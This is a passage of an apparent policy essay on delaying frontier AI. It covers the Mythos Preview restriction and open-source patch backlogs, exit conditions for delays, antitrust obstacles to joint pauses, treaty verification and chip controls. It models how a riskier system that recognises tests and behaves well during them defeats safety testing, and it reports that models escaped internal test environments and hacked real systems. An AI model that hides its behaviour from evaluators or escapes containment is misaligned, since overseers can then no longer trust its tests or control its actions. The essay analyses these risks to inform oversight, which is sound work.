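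These jobs go at very different speeds. A developer controls its own security and can improve it quickly by adding staff. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though that figure doesn't show whether an attacker could still reach the weights. Alignment research depends on having the right system to study, so Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after that system exists. Repairs outside the company may be slowest, because the developer can't do most of them itself. Anthropic ran into this problem when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

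### What the Mythos Preview delay achieved

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

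Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published two days after the June release, distinguishes discovering a software flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

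*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on discovery is less clear. Epoch AI found that published records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But the free credits paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. If so, attackers could already find many of these flaws with other models, and the restriction mainly kept them from exploiting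 flaws more easily.

Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table uses Anthropic's own counts. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
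| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and the software's maintainers patched about 23. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that these may include false alarms.

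A much lower count of repairs has received more attention. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares that with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 figure is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. That makes it the better measure of repairs, although users may not have installed the fixes. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Neither count covers the whole project, because both exclude what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

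Repairs were slow largely because people had to check the findings. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner that projects can ask to use. Poireault describes how maintainers then sort the findings themselves. This gets reports out faster but moves much of the checking to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six were minor, and nine still needed assessment.

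AI can't yet take over the repairs either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to patch six serious and complicated flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely succeeded. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service and checks every finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. Its results suggest that a smaller number of well-checked reports may lead to more repairs than a flood of unchecked ones, though KIberblick has an interest in that comparison.

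The nine-week restriction started the repair of open-source software but was far from finishing it. Under its disclosure policy at the time, Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, so even a maintainer who received a report on the first day of the restriction had almost four weeks left when Fable 5 came out. After that, protection depended heavily on the new model's safeguards. Releasing a model before the repairs are complete can be reasonable if its safeguards are strong enough. Better models need stronger safeguards, so Anthropic later held back newer models while it improved its misuse classifiers.

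Partners with their own security teams probably gained more from the nine weeks. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that less than three weeks of work with frontier models did as much as a year of ordinary attack testing. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented. VulnCheck traces 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attackers using only two of them. Either the repairs came in time or most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

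A longer restriction would have allowed more repairs, but other developers' models were improving too. From January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers only 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. Yet some repairs, such as those to critical infrastructure, take longer than 30 days. A developer that restricts a model to help defenders should start with the flaws that are most dangerous and slowest to fix, since it can't count on a long head start.

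### How much time is enough

Unlike software repair, alignment research has no clear end point, and people who agree that AI should slow down disagree widely about how long the research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while the AI Futures Project thinks the research needs many years.

Amodei's estimate follows from his view of what causes the risk. In his second essay on pacing, he argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If most of the danger comes from failures of care that developers can already study, a year or two of concentrated work could remove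 much of it. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland, writing for AI Futures, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up the research with AI. If he is right, using existing methods more carefully won't be enough, and researchers will have to find a new one. He recommends that developers pause AI research and development as soon as possible and, if governments then fail to agree on a lasting slowdown, resume as slowly as the competition allows.

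Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position a theory of "operational excellence" and objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He and Amodei mainly disagree about whether the same approach will still work when an AI system is more capable than the people supervising it.

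They also have partly different targets. Suppose a system carries a 20 per cent risk today and safety research halves the risk every year. Two years would bring it down to 5 per cent, which fits Amodei's hope of greatly reducing the risk. Reaching 1 per cent would take more than four years, and reaching 0.1 per cent would take nearly eight. The same rate of progress could therefore justify a delay of a year or two or a much longer one, depending on how much risk is acceptable. To get from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent in two years, research would have to cut the risk about fourteenfold each year.

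AI Futures has the stronger argument about confidence. OpenAI's improved safeguards failed about a month after it announced them in August, and alignment tests are becoming less reliable. It would be surprising if developers could be highly confident about a far more capable system within two years. But "many years" isn't a measured estimate either, so a developer that fixes the length of its delay now, at two years or at ten, is guessing how long it will need.

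### Why findings should end a delay

The alternative is to state in advance which findings would end or extend a delay. Bostrom's safety-testing model shows why these exit conditions can work better than a date. In the model, a developer starts out believing that its system's risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system passes with a probability of one minus its current risk.

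Bostrom calculates the best policy for responding to test results, under which the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In some of his scenarios testing brings the launch forward, and in others it lowers the risk at launch. No fixed delay can do both, because the launch date doesn't change with the results.

In this model, a developer gets a new test only after making enough progress on safety, so one that does no safety work learns nothing by waiting. A new test comes about every two months while the risk is falling by 70 per cent a year, but the wait grows to more than four years once the fall slows to 5 per cent a year. Bostrom also assumes the tests are fairly crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

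A simpler example shows how much a few tests can reveal. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent risk, and leave aside any safety improvements. The expected risk is 27.5 per cent. As in Bostrom's model, the safer system passes each test with a probability of 0.95 and the riskier one with a probability of 0.5. After $n$ passes in a row, the chance that the developer has the riskier system is

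$$\frac{0.5^n}{0.5^n+0.95^n}$$

Three passes reduce the probability that the system is the riskier one from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent, and the expected risk to about 11 per cent. A failure on the first test would raise the expected risk to about 46 per cent. A developer with the riskier system would always release it if it launched on a fixed date without testing, but only one time in eight if it required three passes.

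Now suppose the riskier system recognises the tests and behaves well during them, so that it passes each one with probability 0.9. Passing then reveals very little, as the table shows.

| Tests passed in a row | Expected risk if the tests work as intended | Expected risk if the riskier system recognises them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 21.6% |

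With three passes required, the developer would now release the riskier system 73 per cent of the time. Lowering the expected risk to the level that three passes achieved before would take 36 passes in a row. Making the tests more realistic helps more than adding tests. If researchers could make them realistic enough that the riskier system passed only 70 per cent of them, three passes would lower the expected risk to about 18 per cent, a larger reduction than ten passes on the weaker tests would achieve.

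The calculation also treats the tests as independent. If three tests look for the same failure in the same way, a system that passes one will probably pass the others. In the extreme case, three passes provide no more evidence than one, and the expected risk falls only to about 20 per cent.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. Developers now look for this ability, known as evaluation awareness, when they write a system card, the report on a model's abilities and safety tests. One common measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In *Claude Mythos #3*, a review of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz questions a reported fall in this "verbalized" awareness. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned fewer. Only the first would make a pass more informative, so a developer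 shouldn't relax an exit condition just because its model mentions tests less often.

A developer can rely less on such tests by using several kinds of evidence. The table lists suggested exit conditions for each part of the work. The developer would have to fill in the numbers before the delay began.

| Work | Finding that helps end the delay | Finding that extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | No serious unauthorised action during a long, closely monitored trial of ordinary work | An incident that researchers can't explain |
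| Safety verification | Outside auditors find an agreed share of planted flaws | They find a smaller share than in the previous model |
| Security of weights | Hired attackers with a large budget fail to take the weights | They succeed, or the security team doesn't notice the attempt |
| Misuse safeguards | Outside testers fail to get dangerous help after an agreed amount of effort | They get help with a task on the developer's list of dangerous ones |
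| Outside repair | Users have installed fixes for an agreed share of the most serious flaws | Reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them |

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, mainly makes the evidence on alignment and verification less reliable. It matters less for an attempt to steal the weights, which tests the company's defences, or for a count of installed fixes, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. To assess alignment, the company can monitor the model's work on real but reversible tasks, which give it fewer signs that it is in a test.

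A delay with several exit conditions is likely to overrun. If there are five independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met by the planned date, the chance that all five are met by then is 33 per cent. A developer should tell its staff and investors from the start that an overrun is likely, or the pressure to drop the last unmet condition will be hard to resist.

Dates are still useful for review. A developer can promise to publish its results on a certain day and then decide whether to continue the delay, as long as the delay doesn't end automatically on that day. Anthropic's six-week delay partly follows this pattern because the company can extend it in January, but Amodei doesn't say publicly what finding would justify an extension. Some judgement is unavoidable, and Lifland thinks decisions to block a model will remain open to dispute because the science of risk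 assessment is so immature. With clear conditions, outsiders could at least see what the dispute was about.

### How delays go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several resemble events in 2026.

If a pause starts too early, researchers may have little to study, and people may decide that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. A warning can also lose credibility if no disaster follows. VulnCheck argues that the small number of exploited flaws doesn't support the warnings about Mythos Preview. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic, but a successful delay would also result in few attacks. A developer that wants the public to accept another delay needs to record what it expected to happen without the first one.

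Box-ticking replaces useful work with work that is easy to count. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies complete paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real danger. Project Glasswing wasn't safety theater, but its largest figure, nearly 38,000 possible flaws, was its least informative, because finding a flaw doesn't protect people until maintainers fix it. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed findings, though a slower one.

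Risky internal use can continue while a public release is on hold. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Delaying public release would not have prevented these escapes. Amodei has proposed that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and Lifland supports the idea.

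Exit conditions can drift when the people who set them are under pressure. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at about the time one of its models seemed to be reaching one of the framework's thresholds. In a milder case, some serious software flaws had passed the 90-day limit by November without Anthropic publishing them, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension was probably sensible, because publishing unfixed flaws might have helped attackers. But maintainers have less reason to take a deadline seriously once they have seen it pass without consequence.

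Bostrom fears that governments or companies might keep extending a short pause until it amounted to a permanent ban, even if nobody ever decided on one. Very strict conditions for ending the pause make this more likely. In the earlier example, a developer that demanded ten passes in a row would reject the safer system 40 per cent of the time. A condition that requires proof of safety could block every system.

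| What goes wrong | Visible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The delay starts too early | Researchers can't name work that needs the extra time and that current models allow | End it, and state which new capability would justify another |
| Box-ticking | Progress reports count tests run and flaws found but not reductions in danger | Measure results, and drop requirements that never affect a decision |
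| Risky internal use | More staff and AI agents use the model while its release is on hold | Apply the exit conditions to internal use, and let outside evaluators inspect the usage records |
| Conditions drift | The company changes a condition after seeing the results | Publish conditions at the start, and require outside approval for changes |
| The pause becomes permanent | The company extends it repeatedly without any new finding | Require a new decision with evidence each time, and replace conditions that no system could meet |

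Preventing drift can make a permanent pause more likely, because conditions that are hard to weaken are also hard to correct if they prove impossible to meet. An outside body that approves changes can help with both problems if it must explain its decisions publicly and can tighten conditions as well as relax them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the body should lean towards waiting, because a developer can end an overlong delay but can't undo a decisive deployment. The case for waiting is weaker when a rival is close behind.

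## Extending the delay to rivals through law and agreement

A developer with a rival close behind can wait longer if the rival has to wait too. Companies, regulators and groups of states can all extend a delay to other developers, but each leaves some rivals free to continue.

| Who acts | What they can hold back | Who remains free |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own training, internal use and releases | Every other developer |
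| Several developers, by agreement | The same steps at each company that joins | Companies that stay out, and members that cheat |
| A national regulator | Training, internal use and release by every company in the country, and exports of chips | Foreign developers |
| A group of states | All of this in every member state, and chip supplies to the rest | States that stay out, and hidden projects |

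According to Bogaart and colleagues' figures for computing power since 2022, an American law would cover about 72 per cent of the world's total, and an agreement between the United States and China about 82 per cent.

### What companies can do without a law

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan, signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation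 accelerates*.

The open letter's signatories did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for slowing down later. That made it fairly easy to sign. The letter is better evidence about the tools for a slowdown than about support for one, since many of the people who would have to use those tools agreed that they did not yet exist.

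In September, Amodei proposed one such tool, embedded evaluators. These are outside specialists, from METR for example, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, which matters because Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden models make pacing harder to sustain.

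The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the incentives. If a company could gain $1 billion by secretly breaking a pacing rule, and evaluators would catch it 80 per cent of the time, a fine would have to exceed $1.25 billion to deter it. Evaluators who work at a company by invitation can threaten it only with embarrassment. They make the company's promise more believable while it wants to keep that promise, but they can't force it to do so if it changes its mind.

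The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside checks to more companies, again without penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

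| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff group to watch for safety problems in its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for building technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for those safeguards into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

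The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. None of its commitments limits training, internal use or release, so a company could meet every deadline and still develop AI as fast as before. The accord is more useful as preparation for a possible limit, because auditors who already know the companies' systems could start checking compliance much sooner than auditors hired in a crisis.

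A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. Competitors who negotiated such a framework in the United States might be breaking the law.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as bare agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

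The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The table combines these versions with Felstead's view of the law.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
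| Companies agree to pause under certain conditions | High, and a court might condemn it outright |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires the tests and the pauses | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The difficulty is clearest in the second version, where the companies need firm commitments, notice of failures and consequences for cheating to make a pause hold. Those same terms would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

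Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company would still risk years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost.

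Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September 2026 on behalf of paying customers nationwide, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the case shows that it can be enough to attract a lawsuit.

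Fear of antitrust lawsuits also discourages collaboration on matters other than pauses. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 (Amato, *FTC and DOJ request public comments*).

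Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption for AI companies, though many wanted guidance. The Justice Department can provide guidance through a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific plan in advance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition.

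The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would be dangerous because companies could use it to restrict supply for profit. Amodei made a narrower request, for the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least make them legally possible.

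Guidance would be enough for sharing test results and safety research. A statute is the better route to a binding limit on pace, although Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Until then, a company takes much less legal risk by delaying alone and publishing what it learns than by negotiating matching delays with competitors.

### What a national law could add

A national law also binds companies that would never join an agreement. The American government has already delayed some releases without a law designed for that purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These delays show that the government can act quickly,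 but export controls were designed to keep technology from foreign countries, so they are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to train or use at home.

In June 2026, Amodei called for government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed a fuller law, which would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators and waiting periods. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological, hacking, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it commercially. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

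The power over training and internal use goes furthest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls it close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. This power also matters most for delay, since a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Lifland expects many problems with it but supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

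In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, so that states can go further, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

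Congress is not close to passing any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for capability limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but Parekh notes that they did not say who would enforce the limits. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce broad AI legislation, which would still need the President's signature.

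The main objection is that such rules protect the companies already in front. The Trump administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and critics suspect the same motive behind the proposals for regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry can be trusted to restrain itself.

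This objection has some force because compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If tests and audits cost $20 million for each model, they add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20 per cent to that of a $100 million run. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting models well below the frontier, so that the rules fall mainly on the leaders, but a challenger would still face the full cost just as it was catching up. Safety thresholds can also favour a leader with a large safety team, while a fixed cap on computing power would slow the leader more than smaller competitors. The government could pay for the tests and give challengers free access to them. It should also set the thresholds without relying on the leading company's advice, even if that company was right to ask for them.

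### Talks with China and a draft treaty

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and by late 2026 the two governments had agreed on very little that would slow them. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first limits on nuclear arsenals until 1972.

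Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 20 times the proposed limit. People could still use existing models.

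The draft also requires owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. An H100 can perform roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation, which is why the draft exempts smaller clusters. A thousand would need only 29 days. Members would also restrict research into more efficient training, and could act against a dangerous project in a country outside the agreement, with force as a last resort.

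The agreement goes well beyond pacing and asks governments to give up a technology they regard as vital to their economies and armed forces. It sets a low limit to leave a wide margin between what members may do and what would be dangerous, so that small violations matter less. A limit just below the dangerous level would let members do more, but inspectors would have to catch every breach.

Lifland names this draft and Plan A, his own group's proposal, as two possible models for an international deal. He recommends an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate, and would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would proceed slowly and keep trying to slow China down.

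A pause of this kind is a more convincing signal than a speech because the country that pauses gives something up. But the American lead is about six months, and the talks that produced the 1972 nuclear limits took two and a half years. If the United States stopped completely for that long and China did not, China would be far ahead by the end. Fearon's argument about shifting power also applies, since China would have less reason to sign a deal as its position improved. The United States could reduce this risk by stopping for three months, which would use up half its lead, and extending the pause only if China accepted a first set of limits that both sides could check.

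AI Futures Project suggests in its August essay starting with domestic rules and expanding them internationally later. It argues that these rules would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. It probably could for a few months, but over several years China would have time to catch up by doing its own research.

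### Checking whether others comply

An agreement to limit training is easier to check than one to limit ideas, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a lot of electricity.

Inspectors would start by counting AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare its output with the chips that owners declare. The count would miss smuggled chips and any that China made secretly, and the millions sold before anyone kept a register would be hard to trace.

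The next step is to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s needs around 150 megawatts, and satellites can pick out its cooling equipment and electrical substations. A thousand chips need only about 1.5 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras, much as they do at nuclear facilities. They would then have to determine what the chips were doing. Monitoring devices could record power use and network traffic, which usually follow different patterns during training than when a model is answering customers' questions. Inspectors could also repeat a small sample of the declared calculations and check that the results match. But reinforcement learning can look a lot like ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time producing answers. The monitoring devices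 must also not leak commercial or military secrets to the other side.

Research is the hardest activity to check, because a better training method may be only a few pages of code. Inspectors would depend largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

| Step | What inspectors can observe | What a cheat can hide | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers | Smuggled chips, old stock, secret production | Companies have records, but there is no international register |
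| Find data centres | Buildings, cooling, power supply | Small sites, or chips inside other facilities | Analysts already use satellite images for this |
| Inspect declared sites | Number and type of chips | Chips moved between visits | Routine at nuclear sites, untried for AI treaties |
| Identify the work | Power use, network traffic, repeated calculations | Training disguised as ordinary use | Mostly research designs and prototypes |
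| Monitor research | What staff and documents reveal | New methods and small experiments | Depends on people, with no reliable technical method |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verify compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If each approach independently caught only 40 per cent of violations, about 5 per cent would escape all six. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. A year later, the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter still thought the necessary tools were missing.

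Imperfect checks may be good enough at first. Suppose a frontier model takes $10^{27}$ operations to train. A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would need about 79 years, so a violator would need a much larger site, which satellites could find. This protection weakens if research continues. If better methods cut the computing power needed threefold each year, then after five years the same cluster could train an equivalent model in about four months. If they cut it tenfold each year, the cluster could do so in about a month after only three years. A long agreement therefore has to either keep lowering its limit on training compute or slow research as well as training, and research is the activity inspectors are least able to check.

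### Slowing a rival that refuses

A government that can't reach an agreement with a rival can still restrict what the rival can buy. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls.

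These controls can lengthen a lead but probably can't turn it into years of delay. Cutting a rival's speed by a fifth lengthens a six-month stop to only seven and a half months. To stop for two years, the United States would have to slow the rival to a quarter of America's normal pace. Cutting off three-quarters of the rival's new chips might not slow it that much if it could still copy American models and improve its own methods.

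A rival can also evade the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. The Chip Security bill would make smuggling harder by requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. It wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stayed in the declared country, so cloud companies would also need to check who their customers were.

Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the chip supply chain as an important source of leverage for any attempt at restraint. If China no longer needed foreign chips, the United States would lose that leverage and inspectors would lose their best starting point for counting chips. Supporters can reply that China wants its own industry anyway, and that restricting chipmaking equipment slows it down. That is a fair answer for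 the next few years, but the limited time makes an early agreement more valuable.

The political objection is that controls make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, and says this belief has locked the two countries into a struggle for dominance. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies weaken their standing as rule-makers when they build governance to exclude others. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. Such a process would give more countries a say, but it would probably be slow, and a deal between the two leading countries wouldn't need to wait for it.

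Export controls on chips are most useful for delay if the United States is willing to relax them in exchange for concessions. It could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections and a limit on training, and stop the sales if inspectors found a violation. China would then gain something by slowing down, whereas controls that stay in place whatever it does slow it without giving it a reason to hold back.

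### Threatening to disable a rival's project

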